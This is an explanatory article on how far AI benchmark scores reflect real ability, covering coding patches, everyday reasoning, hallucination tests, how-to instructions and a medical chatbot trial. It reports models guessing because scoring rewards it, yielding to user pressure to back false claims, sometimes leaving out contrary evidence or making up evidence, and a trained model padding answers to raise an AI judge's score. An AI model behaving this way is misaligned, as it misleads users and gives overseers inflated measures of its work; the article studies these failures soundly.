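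Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, the models' adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below their benchmark score. The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style, which a developer could easily fix, and others for critical failures: they broke other code or did not solve the problem.

The study probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they would in ordinary work. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise a patch after a reviewer comments on it. METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the faults. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, and later models may do better. But a person who asks a chatbot for advice often has only the first answer to go on and no reviewer to check it.

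METR also checked whether the tests rejected acceptable patches. Among 27 tasks where a patch had failed the tests, METR's maintainers found only one where they would have accepted it. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that the tests often reject correct fixes, but the two checks used different standards. OpenAI's engineers asked whether a correct patch could fail the tests, whereas METR's maintainers decided whether they would accept the actual patch into their project, and they rejected many patches that had passed the tests. METR's 27 tasks were also not a random sample.

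### When the claim is broader than the test

A written driving test can be free of errors and still be weak evidence of whether someone can park. Researchers call this a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is used to judge. The written test has good construct validity for knowledge of road signs but poor construct validity for driving ability.

Companies often cite results in maths and science to present reasoning models as good at reasoning in general. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, tested whether that holds for ordinary conversation. They wrote 200 short arguments, 20 for each of ten patterns, and asked models whether the conclusion followed. Formal logic and everyday judgement agree on some patterns; for example, if it is raining, and rain makes the ground wet, then the ground is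 wet. They differ on others. Standard formal logic allows the step from "You are obliged to tell the truth" to "You are obliged to tell the truth or lie", which hardly anyone would accept in conversation.

The four reasoning models were almost perfect where formal logic and everyday judgement agreed, and did much worse where they differed. For example, one pattern of argument starts with "2 + 2 does not equal 5" and concludes "if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside". Formal logic permits this because it counts a conditional as true whenever its first half is false. The reasoning models accepted such arguments almost every time. Models without reasoning training, when told to think step by step, often came closer to everyday judgement, even when both kinds of model had started from the same base model. Telling the reasoning models to use common sense helped only partly.

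It's debatable whether these answers are errors. A logic teacher would mark "yes" as correct for the blue car, and the question "does this follow?" doesn't specify a standard. The experiment also used seven open-weight models (ones anybody can download), so it can't show how the strongest commercial systems would behave. But it shows that a model can master formal logic without reading ordinary sentences the way the speaker meant them. Someone who asks a model whether a tenancy agreement allows a cat needs it to understand what the wording was meant to say, and a score in formal logic is poor evidence that it can.

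The programming results show the same mismatch. A score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified means that 60% of the model's patches passed tests written for old, public problems, not that the model can fix 60% of real faults in open-source software. METR had already found that experienced developers worked more slowly when they used the AI tools of early 2025, at a time when the best models solved 40% to 52% of the benchmark's tasks on their own. METR points out that this result is a little less surprising given the gap between passing the tests and writing patches that maintainers would accept.

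### How far the defence of benchmarks holds

Benchmarks remain popular because, once somebody has written the tests, anyone can run them on a new model quickly and without human reviewers, and every model gets the same tasks. Reading 296 patches by hand for each new release would be much slower. METR advises forecasters to treat a score as one piece of evidence among several, but doesn't argue against using benchmarks to compare models.

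The FrontierMath correction supports using scores for comparison. Errors in 42% of the problems had lowered all the models' scores, but their ranking stayed much the same after the correction. The scores also seem to reflect real gains in mathematics. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the corrected benchmark, with 88% on Tier 4, the hardest set. OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems, which is a reason for caution about its own models' scores but can't explain a competitor's result.

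Comparisons are less reliable in programming. METR estimated each model's time horizon twice, once using the automated tests and once using the maintainers' decisions. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
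| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

*METR's estimates for tasks in SWE-bench Verified.*

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks first by both the tests and the maintainers' decisions. GPT-5 ranks second by the tests but ties for last among the maintainers, who often objected to the quality of its code. A company choosing between GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have picked a different model depending on which measure it used. METR warns that the individual estimates are rough because most tasks in the benchmark are of similar length, and it considers only the large overall gap between the two methods reliable.

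It is harder to tell whether acceptance by maintainers is improving as fast as the scores. Across the five models, the acceptance rate rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the scores, but without GPT-5 that difference shrinks to 4 points, with a large margin of error. *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a commentary on METR's data, found that a flat line fits the acceptance rates better than a rising one and concluded that models had not improved at programming for over a year, but five models are far too few to support that conclusion. The acceptance rate also doesn't capture some progress. It barely changed between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but many patches went from failing the tests to having only poor style, which leaves a developer with less to repair.

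Benchmarks are also more expensive than they look, because people have to keep checking them. The audit of SWE-bench Verified used at least six engineers per task, even though three experts had already reviewed every task. The recommended replacement for SWE-bench Verified lasted only months, and during that time developers reported scores on tasks that were partly broken. AI agents now make such audits easier, and in OpenAI's second audit they found most of the kinds of fault that the engineers found. OpenAI also wants experienced developers to write more benchmarks specifically for testing models. It already has one in which professionals write the tasks in private and trained reviewers grade the work, but this approach loses much of the speed and low cost that made benchmarks attractive.

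## How often do reasoning models state false facts?

Researchers usually measure how often a model states false facts by splitting its answers into claims and looking for evidence on each one. GPT-5 models got as few as about 1% of their claims wrong on one test, but GPT-5 with reasoning had an error rate of about 65% on another. Much of the gap comes from what the testers asked and what they counted as an error.

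### How researchers check claims

Checking claims by hand is slow. In *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), two postgraduate students took around ten hours to label just over 120 claims from ten answers about research papers, because they first had to understand the papers. Large tests therefore usually use a language model with a search engine to check claims.

SAFE, a popular program of this kind, runs five Google searches for each claim and decides whether the results support it. But it reads only the snippets in the search results, so it may reject a true claim if the evidence is in a table or footnote, or accept a false one if a snippet is vaguely worded.

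Fan and colleagues built a checker that opens the sources, including PDFs. It searches up to five times per claim, stopping when it has enough evidence, then picks out the most relevant passages (up to about 1,500 words) and gives a verdict. Its verdicts on whether a source supported a claim matched the students' 88% of the time, while the students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

The error rate also depends on which claims are checked. A model can lower its claim-level error rate by padding its answers with obvious statements. Fan and colleagues checked five randomly chosen claims from each answer, so a long answer counts no more than a short one. Padding still affects the rate, because the random sample will include some of it.

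### Right, wrong and "I don't know"

Short factual questions avoid most of these difficulties, because each has one correct answer and nobody has to split the answer into claims. In a closed-book test, the model answers from memory, without searching the web. It can answer correctly, answer incorrectly, or abstain by saying "I don't know".

Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test covering subjects such as law, health, business and programming, with three measures. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. The net score, which runs from −100 to 100, adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores abstentions. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did *not* get right.

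The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, rather than among all questions. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reported an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86% for GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting. The model did not answer 43% of the questions correctly, and 86% of 43% is 37%. So out of 100 questions, GPT-5.5 got about 57 right and 37 wrong, and it abstained or gave a partial answer on the other 6. Its net score was therefore about 20.

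GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model at the time, but it also guessed often. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of 36%, meaning that it gave wrong answers to 36% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. It therefore gave wrong answers to at most 36% of all questions, or 18% if it got half of them right.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of the test, which has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become too easy, along with 600 that it had published, and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable, and most models score lower on the new one.

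Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first by net score, with 54, and Claude Fable 5.1 third, with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, so its net score implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Carbon's net score and 11% hallucination rate imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong.

| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
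|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% |

*Shares of all questions, calculated from the published rates and rounded.*

Which of the two newer models is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Fable 5.1 is better for someone who can check every answer in seconds, because it answers more questions correctly. On these figures, Carbon is the better choice when the harm from a wrong answer is more than about half the benefit of a right one.

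A model that can answer very few questions can still get a low hallucination rate by declining nearly all the others, so a low rate alone doesn't make a model useful. On the first version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

### When the source exists but doesn't support the claim

HalluHard tests the kind of longer answers that professionals might ask for. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After the first answer, another language model writes two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The tested model is instructed to cite sources for its factual claims.

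A claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't exist, the citation has incorrect details, or the source doesn't support the claim. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of the three fields with citations, which gave up to 1,500 claims per model in each field. In programming, where answers rarely cite anything, they checked 600 whole responses per model for software packages, functions or options that don't exist.

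| Model | Legal cases | Research | Medical guidelines | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

*Hallucination rates on HalluHard. The programming column counts responses and the others count claims, so the average mixes the two.*

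Web search cut the average rate for Opus 4.5 from 60% to 30%. But with search, Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on programming and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal cases. Both models have had successors since the test, so these rates describe the best models of late 2025.

Fan and colleagues give an example of a false claim that looks well sourced. A model wrote that SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge", and cited the paper that introduced it. The paper exists and the citation was correct, but the paper stresses that the answers to SimpleQA's questions should not change over time.

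Errors like this are much more common than invented sources. On the research questions, Opus 4.5 without search got the source wrong for 38.6% of claims, and 83.9% of claims lacked support in the source. With search, it got the source wrong for 7.0% of claims, and 29.5% lacked support. GPT-5.2 with search got only 6.4% of its sources wrong, but 51.6% of its claims lacked support.

Many readers check a citation only by clicking the link to see whether the paper exists. With Opus 4.5 and web search, about 30 of every 100 claims are bad, and this check would expose about 7 of them. With GPT-5.2, it would expose about 6 of 53. Search makes errors rarer but harder to notice, because most of the remaining bad claims come with a real source.

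The models' inability to open PDF files from the links they found explains part of this. Many research papers are hard to get in any other form, so a model could find the right paper without being able to read its details. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often than Opus 4.5, which relied more on encyclopedias. Fan and colleagues think this probably explains the difference between the two.

In the fields with citations, the rate of false facts rose as conversations got longer. A model's earlier answers are part of the input for its next one, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references from the first turn reappeared later. In programming, the rate fell from turn to turn, probably because the questions became narrower. For example, a conversation might start with building a whole program and end with fixing one function.

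### How 1% and 65% can both be right

GPT-5's hallucination rate depends heavily on the test. LongFact requires long answers about subjects that the web covers well, and Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models can reach a rate of about 1% on it, even without web search. In OpenAI's own test on everyday ChatGPT conversations, the reasoning version of GPT-5 got 4.5% of its claims wrong with web search available. On HalluHard without search, its hallucination rate was 64.8%.

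The most obvious difference is that HalluHard tests obscure knowledge, which a typical ChatGPT conversation seldom requires. Half of HalluHard's research questions concern papers cited only 5 to 30 times, and the questions ask for details that may appear nowhere outside the paper.

HalluHard also has a stricter standard than tests that only check whether a statement is true. If a model correctly states that a drug can damage the liver but cites a guideline that doesn't mention it, HalluHard counts a hallucination, while those tests count no error. Both standards are defensible, because a patient may only care whether the drug is dangerous, but a doctor who has to justify a decision needs the cited guideline to support the claim.

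The test also demands citations, so a model without web search has to recall both a fact and its source from memory, which is difficult and rather artificial. The 60% for Opus 4.5 without search is therefore a poor estimate of how often its ordinary statements are false. The 30% with search is more relevant, since people do ask chatbots to find sources.

An average over ordinary use can also hide a very high error rate on difficult questions. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's claims are about obscure details and 60% of those are wrong, while only 1% of the rest are. The overall error rate would be about 4%, close to OpenAI's figure for GPT-5. That average is a reasonable guide for someone asking about a famous battle, but not for a lawyer looking for cases to cite in court, who needs obscure details.

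Developers' figures are also weak because the company picks the conversations, decides what counts as an error and runs the checker. OpenAI at least used real traffic, which outsiders don't have. HalluHard is independent, but Fan and colleagues designed it to be hard, so it doesn't measure how often an average user gets a false answer.

### Does reasoning help?

On HalluHard, reasoning lowered the average error rate over the four fields from 71.8% to 64.8% for GPT-5 and from 58.8% to 53.8% for GPT-5.2. DeepSeek's model did no better with reasoning (76.8%) than without it (75.8%).

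Once reasoning is on, increasing it does not reliably lower the rate of false facts. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with reasoning off, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5's rate barely changed, from 46.2% at low to 44.8% at high.

But the higher settings did make Opus 4.5's answers longer. The number of claims available for checking rose from 1,184 to 1,454, even with the limit of five per answer. Although the share of bad claims fell slightly, their number rose from about 547 to about 651. The number of good claims also rose, from about 637 to about 803.

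Reasoning also affects how often a model abstains from answering. Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions about artworks and papers, some real but obscure and others invented. The models tended to abstain when the item was invented and guess when it was real. GPT-5.2 abstained much more often with reasoning than without it, especially on the real items, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less with it. An earlier study found that reasoning makes models abstain less, so the effect seems to depend on how a developer trains the model.

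### Questions that assume something false

People often ask questions that already contain a mistake. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested whether reasoning helps models notice such mistakes. They collected about 13,000 true, false and mixed claims on health, science and general knowledge, and turned each into five increasingly insistent questions. For the false claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, the mildest question would ask whether the wall is visible from there, a stronger one would mention the evidence for the claim, and the strongest would demand a report with citations to prove it.

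Six models answered the questions with reasoning switched on and off. Another language model judged whether each answer agreed with the claim, disagreed or stayed neutral. An answer counted as accurate if it agreed with a true claim, disagreed with a false one or stayed neutral on a mixed one.

With reasoning, accuracy rose by 2 to 11 percentage points, but the models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims. When the user demanded a report supporting the claim, the models failed to challenge 37% to 70%. Some of these failures may reflect obedience to the user more than a lack of knowledge, but the report would still mislead its readers.

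The averages don't show that some models changed differently on true and false claims. Reasoning raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on true claims from 70.4% to 82.8% but barely changed it on false ones (71.6% to 73.2%). With reasoning, Qwen 3 8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, became more accurate on false claims (54.7% to 67.2%) but less accurate on true ones (76.8% to 69.8%). Much of its improvement on false claims may therefore come from disagreeing more often in general.

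Reasoning also made the answers more decisive. On mixed claims, where a neutral answer is correct, reasoning lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 18.5% to 5.0% and GPT-5 Mini's from 22.1% to 17.5%.

To find out where the reasoning goes wrong, Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 answers in which two of the models had supported a false claim. In 57% of these cases the model expressed some doubt in its chain of thought, which a user who sees only the final answer would miss. In most of those, the model then made small errors as it gathered supporting evidence, and its final answer was coherent and confident but wrong. In 43% of the 240 cases the model left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts, and in about 12% it made up evidence.

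The six models were from 2025 and did not include the strongest of that year, so newer models may do better. A language model also wrote most of the questions. But the comparison between reasoning on and off is unusually well controlled, because each pair of results comes from the same model answering the same questions.

### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models guess because training and testing reward guessing. Their peer-reviewed version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), splits the problem into two stages.

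The first is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Any model of this kind can also serve as a test of whether a statement is valid: if the model gives the statement a high enough probability, count it as valid, and otherwise count it as an error. Kalai and colleagues apply this test to a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors. They prove that, apart from some usually small corrections,

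rate of errors the model writes ≥ 2 × rate of statements it misclassifies.

Spelling follows patterns, so a model can easily tell good spelling from bad and rarely misspells a word. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has never seen someone's birthday can't tell the right date from the other 364. It will misclassify many dates and, by the theorem, also write many wrong ones. In a simplified setting, the share of false answers is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. This fits HalluHard's results on obscure papers.

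Later training can teach a model to say "I don't know", but most tests then penalise it for doing so. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a model with a probability *p* of getting a question right earns *p* points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining, so guessing gives it a higher average score even if *p* is 1%.

On SimpleQA, OpenAI's older o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but made far more errors. It answered nearly every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstained. Accuracy counts only right answers, so guessing can raise it while adding many errors. If two models each know the answers to 50 questions out of 100, and a guess on the rest has a 20% chance of being right, the model that guesses will get about 60 right and 40 wrong. The one that abstains will get 50 right and none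 wrong.

Penalizing wrong answers changes the best strategy. If a wrong answer loses *L* points, a guess with probability *p* of being correct scores *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which is more than zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*).

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Guess only if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

With a one-point penalty, the abstaining model in the example wins 50 to 20. GPT-5.5's answers on AA-Omniscience would score about −54 with a three-point penalty, so a model that answered "I don't know" to every question would score higher.

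Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can adjust to it. They tried this on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a remedy for guessing, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary marking, the remedy reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the penalty, the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty tested.

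That comparison makes the proposal look a little better than it should. When there was no penalty, Kalai and colleagues replaced the remedy with a different technique, in which the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. The results without the remedy may be more informative. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero, even though the question stated the penalty. They would have scored higher by never answering, so stating the penalty did not eliminate their overconfidence.

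The experiment shows that right-or-wrong marking makes a useful remedy look bad, but it doesn't show that changing the tests would change the models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that evaluations set the wrong incentives but accepts that they don't directly cause hallucinations. GPT-5-mini's frequent abstentions suggest that developers can also train for more than benchmark scores.

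Some leaderboards no longer score models on accuracy alone. In Artificial Analysis's overall index of model intelligence, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10 points out of 100, and 1 minus the hallucination rate counts for another 5. The guessing model in the example would earn 6 of these 15 points and the abstaining model 10. But a model that never answered would still earn 5, which seems too generous when the guesser earns only 6.

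The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the question. Someone stuck on a crossword clue would rather have a guess than nothing, but someone asking about a drug dose needs near certainty, and few people tell a chatbot which situation they are in. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that how serious an error is depends on the context. Their paper appeared online on 22 April 2026. The next day, Artificial Analysis published its results for GPT-5.5, which had the highest accuracy of any model and a hallucination rate of 86%.

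## Does step-by-step advice work when someone follows it?

About 8.5% of ChatGPT conversations ask for how-to advice, according to a count by Chatterji and colleagues cited in *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026). The most direct way to test such advice is to follow it, but this is impractical for thousands of answers about tasks such as cooking, building furniture and selling flats. Large tests therefore compare a model's written instructions with a set that the researchers trust.

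### How to mark instructions without following them

Chang and colleagues started from 980,000 web tutorials on 14 topics, ranging from cooking to law. They had GPT-4.1 extract the procedures and discard any that a judge couldn't assess from the text alone, such as those that depend on a particular product or on what a screen shows. They also dropped procedures with fewer than 5 or more than 15 steps. This left about 351,000, of which 7,000 (500 per topic) became a benchmark called How2Bench.

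Each item has a goal, a list of tools and materials, and the steps from the original web page, which serve as the reference. The tested model receives the goal, the list and the number of steps. It must write exactly that many steps, each a short sentence with one main action. An AI judge then compares the model's steps with the reference and lists any critical failures.

The failure can be an omission, an unnecessary action, a contradiction, severe vagueness or some other departure from the reference, as long as it is critical. For example, if the goal is to make a flowerpot as a gift, a different message on the pot is not a critical failure.

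Each procedure scores 1 if it has no critical failures and 0 if it has any, and the benchmark score is the average. A recipe with nine good steps and one ruinous one therefore scores 0, which seems right because the one bad step spoils the whole dish.

One test item asks for spiced nuts with a crisp candy glaze, made in a slow cooker. In the reference recipe, the cook preheats the slow cooker, cooks the coated nuts on high for 15 minutes with the lid on, then takes the lid off and cooks them on low for two to three hours. In the model's version, the cook uses low heat, "stirring occasionally, until the glaze thickens", with no cooking time or mention of the lid. The judge marked this as a critical failure because the cook can't tell which settings to use or for how long. An experienced cook might manage with "until the glaze thickens", but a beginner could easily leave the lid on for an hour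 and end up with wet nuts.

GPT-5 scored highest, at 68.0%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 64.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 56.1%. Even the best of these 2025 models therefore failed critically in about a third of cases. A few failures were refusals, as when GPT-5 declined to give steps for a laboratory procedure. More often, the models left out a required action, time, quantity or temperature, or gave a wrong value. Gemini, for example, explained how to sell a share in a jointly owned flat but left out the 30-day period in which the other owners may buy it first.

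Longer procedures failed more often. Each additional step lowered GPT-5's odds of avoiding a critical failure by about 15%. If it had a 68% chance of success on one procedure, its chance on a similar one with five more steps would be about 48%. Success also varied by topic. Alibaba's small Qwen3 8B succeeded on 59.6% of the procedures about education and jobs, but on only 31.3% of those about the home and hobbies and 25.8% of the industrial ones.

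### How people and AI judges disagree about failures

To check the AI judge against human verdicts, Chang and colleagues hired annotators through Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. They chose procedures that didn't require specialist knowledge. In the pilot, many annotators either counted every departure from the reference as a critical failure or missed obvious failures because the text read well.

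Krippendorff's alpha measures how well annotators agree, with 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. In the pilot it was 0.273. Chang and colleagues then improved the training, added examples, gave candidates a short test and kept the three who understood the task best. On 200 new examples, alpha rose to 0.593. Because the training and the people changed together, the rise doesn't show how much the training alone helped. Annotators can also agree and still be wrong, since all three could make the same mistake.

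The annotators had advantages over an ordinary user. They could see the reference next to the model's answer, and in the final version they had to click through every step and wait at least 90 seconds before submitting. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has only the chatbot's answer and will probably miss more errors.

For the full benchmark, Chang and colleagues used a small judge model they had trained on GPT-5's verdicts. It agreed with the majority of annotators on 80.5% of the examples, a little less often than the annotators agreed with each other. But the scores depend heavily on the judge. Qwen3 8B scored 38.5% with this judge, 32.6% with GPT-5 and 20.1% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The order of the models stayed the same, so How2Bench is better for ranking models than for estimating how often their instructions work.

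The judge can also be inconsistent. In one published example, a laboratory procedure for copying DNA, Claude Opus 4.5's answer called for "appropriate cycling conditions" and Gemini's called for a program "optimized" for the purpose. Neither gave the temperatures or times, but the judge failed Gemini for vagueness and passed Claude.

Wordier answers tend to score higher, too. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with the judge's verdicts as one reward and closeness to the reference's length as another, and its score rose from 38.5% to 48.6%. In an earlier run without the length reward, its answers grew to about one and a half times the reference's length and its score reached 67.0%, almost level with GPT-5. Some of the extra text may have been useful, but they had already found that padding a procedure could raise its score even when they tried to add no new information.

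### Writing a plan and putting one in order

A single score for a whole procedure doesn't show which part of the planning went wrong. *StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the parts. It took 6,885 procedures in 81 categories from the how-to website wikiHow and made five tests from each. It also asked models to write the whole plan from the goal alone, and a small AI judge checked these plans for critical failures, defined much as in How2Bench.

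| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best score of any model |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the last step from four options | 75.7% | 78.8% |
| Choose a missing step from four options | 73.6% | 78.2% |
| Find the one wrong step | 66.5% | 71.1% |
| Put shuffled steps in order | 63.0% | 63.0% |
| Write the next step | 79.7% | 79.7% |
| Write the whole plan | 92.1% | 92.1% |

*Results on StepBench. Gemini 3 Flash has the best score where GPT-5.6 Sol does not.*

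GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a valid plan for 92.1% of the goals but restored the original order of only 63.0% of the procedures, even though it was given all the steps. It correctly ordered 86.8% of the procedures with two steps but only 33.1% of those with nine or more.

This looks worse than it is because the ordering test accepts only the reference's order, while a model that writes its own plan can use any order that works. Someone making a salad can wash the lettuce before or after mixing the dressing, but the test would mark one of these orders wrong. Longer procedures also have many more ways to differ from the reference, since the number of possible orders rises from two for two steps to 362,880 for nine. Sol still scored 76.6 on the longest procedures on a measure of closeness to the reference order, where 100 is a perfect match.

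Some of the references are faulty as well. Rahmani and colleagues had GPT-4.1 remove unnecessary steps from the wikiHow articles and reorder the rest where needed. Three annotators checked 200 of the results and, by majority vote, judged only 81.5% correct. In the others, GPT-4.1 may have dropped a necessary step or put the steps in an illogical order, so a model that disagreed with such a reference might have been right.

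Across 14 model configurations, those that scored well on ordering steps also tended to write valid plans, with a rank correlation of 0.96. This doesn't show that better ordering causes better plans, since a stronger model will usually be better at both.

These results are also weak evidence of what reasoning adds, because Rahmani and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning switched off. The cleanest comparison is Qwen3 32B, which they ran with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised its ordering score by 1.0 point and its share of valid plans by 1.9 points. Command A Reasoning's share of valid plans was 14.6 points higher than the ordinary Command A's, but the two models were trained separately, so other differences may explain part of the gap.

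The 92.1% may be too high for newer subjects. Rahmani and colleagues repeated the tests on 214 procedures from articles that wikiHow published in 2026. After adjusting for topic and length, they found that Sol's share of valid plans was 15.7 percentage points lower than on the older procedures. All the other configurations also did worse on the newer procedures than on the older ones.

Memorisation of the older articles may explain part of this drop, but probably not all of it. Chang and colleagues tested the effect by including the source pages of some procedures up to ten times in the training data of two smaller models. This raised scores on those procedures by at most 3.3 points for one model and 6.1 for the other. The 2026 procedures may also be harder, and Rahmani and colleagues say their comparison can't settle the question.

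### Why 68% and 92% are not comparable

Scores from these two benchmarks aren't directly comparable, as the results of two older models tested on both show. The difference between GPT-5's 68% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 92% therefore doesn't measure how much models improved.

| Model | How2Bench | StepBench, whole plans |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 35.3% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 46.0% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | not tested |
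| GPT-5.6 Sol | not tested | 92.1% |

*Share of procedures without a critical failure, according to each benchmark's own judge.*

Qwen3 32B scored almost 28 points higher on StepBench than on How2Bench. That is more than the 24 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the change of test could account for the whole apparent improvement. StepBench's procedures are shorter, with a median of four steps, while How2Bench excludes any with fewer than five. How2Bench also fixes the number of steps and requires the model to keep each one short, which leaves less room for details. The two tests also use different models as judges, and changing the judge can nearly halve a score.

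### What a paper test leaves out

How2Bench gives the model the list of tools and materials, so it can't test whether the model would have listed the right ones. The hammer missing from o1's birdhouse instructions would not have counted against o1. Neither benchmark checks whether readers own the tools, can buy the materials or would notice that the wood is too damp to use.

The two benchmarks also don't test whether the reader has the necessary skill. One How2Bench reference explains how to make a patterned glass vessel by rolling coloured glass canes around a collar to form a cup, twisting it, making a second cup with the opposite twist, and blowing the second inside the first. A model that repeated these steps would get full marks. A glassblower could perhaps follow them, but nobody else could, and a beginner who tried might get badly burned.

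Comparing a model's advice with a reference is particularly weak at catching safety problems. Rahmani and colleagues instruct their judge to rely on the goal and the reference and to use as little outside knowledge as possible. This makes the verdicts more consistent, but if the reference omits a warning to switch off the electricity, the judge is unlikely to flag the same omission in the model's advice.

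Most of the references are themselves untested. Credentialed experts helped write 96.1% of the wikiHow articles behind StepBench, but wikiHow labels only 59 of the 2,920 articles (2%) as physically tested by its staff. Chang and colleagues say that their score doesn't guarantee that a procedure works and can't replace expert review or a real attempt where safety matters.

Paper tests also start from a complete question. Chang and colleagues rewrote each goal to be as specific as possible and to include any constraints. A person with a problem has to work out what to tell the model, understand the reply and decide what to do, and a mistake at any of these steps can make otherwise good advice fail.

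### When people consult a medical chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK that measured how much goes wrong at these points. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student getting a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Each participant imagined being the patient and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They also listed the medical conditions they had considered.

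Bean and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. They collected 600 responses from each of the four groups. A course of action counted as correct if it matched the one the three doctors had agreed on. Four other doctors had drawn up lists of relevant conditions, and a response counted as correct on conditions if it named at least one of them.

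When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%.

The people without a model, who had a search engine, chose what to do just as well and were better at naming conditions. Their odds of naming a relevant one were 1.76 times as high. For instance, if a third of the people with a model named one, about 47% of those without a model would. The people with a model did worse on this measure even though the model could give the right answer 95% of the time.

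Bean and colleagues searched the conversations to see where the right answers got lost.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

*The participants' own final answers included a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases.*

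On average, the models named a relevant condition in about 95 of 100 cases when tested alone and in about 69 of 100 conversations with participants. The participants then reported a relevant condition in fewer than 35 of 100 cases, so the larger drop came after the model had given its answer. Command R+ was the weakest of the three models when tested alone but did best in conversation, so the ranking from the test without people would have misled someone choosing between them.

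Part of the earlier loss came from what people typed. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message left out necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to suggest.

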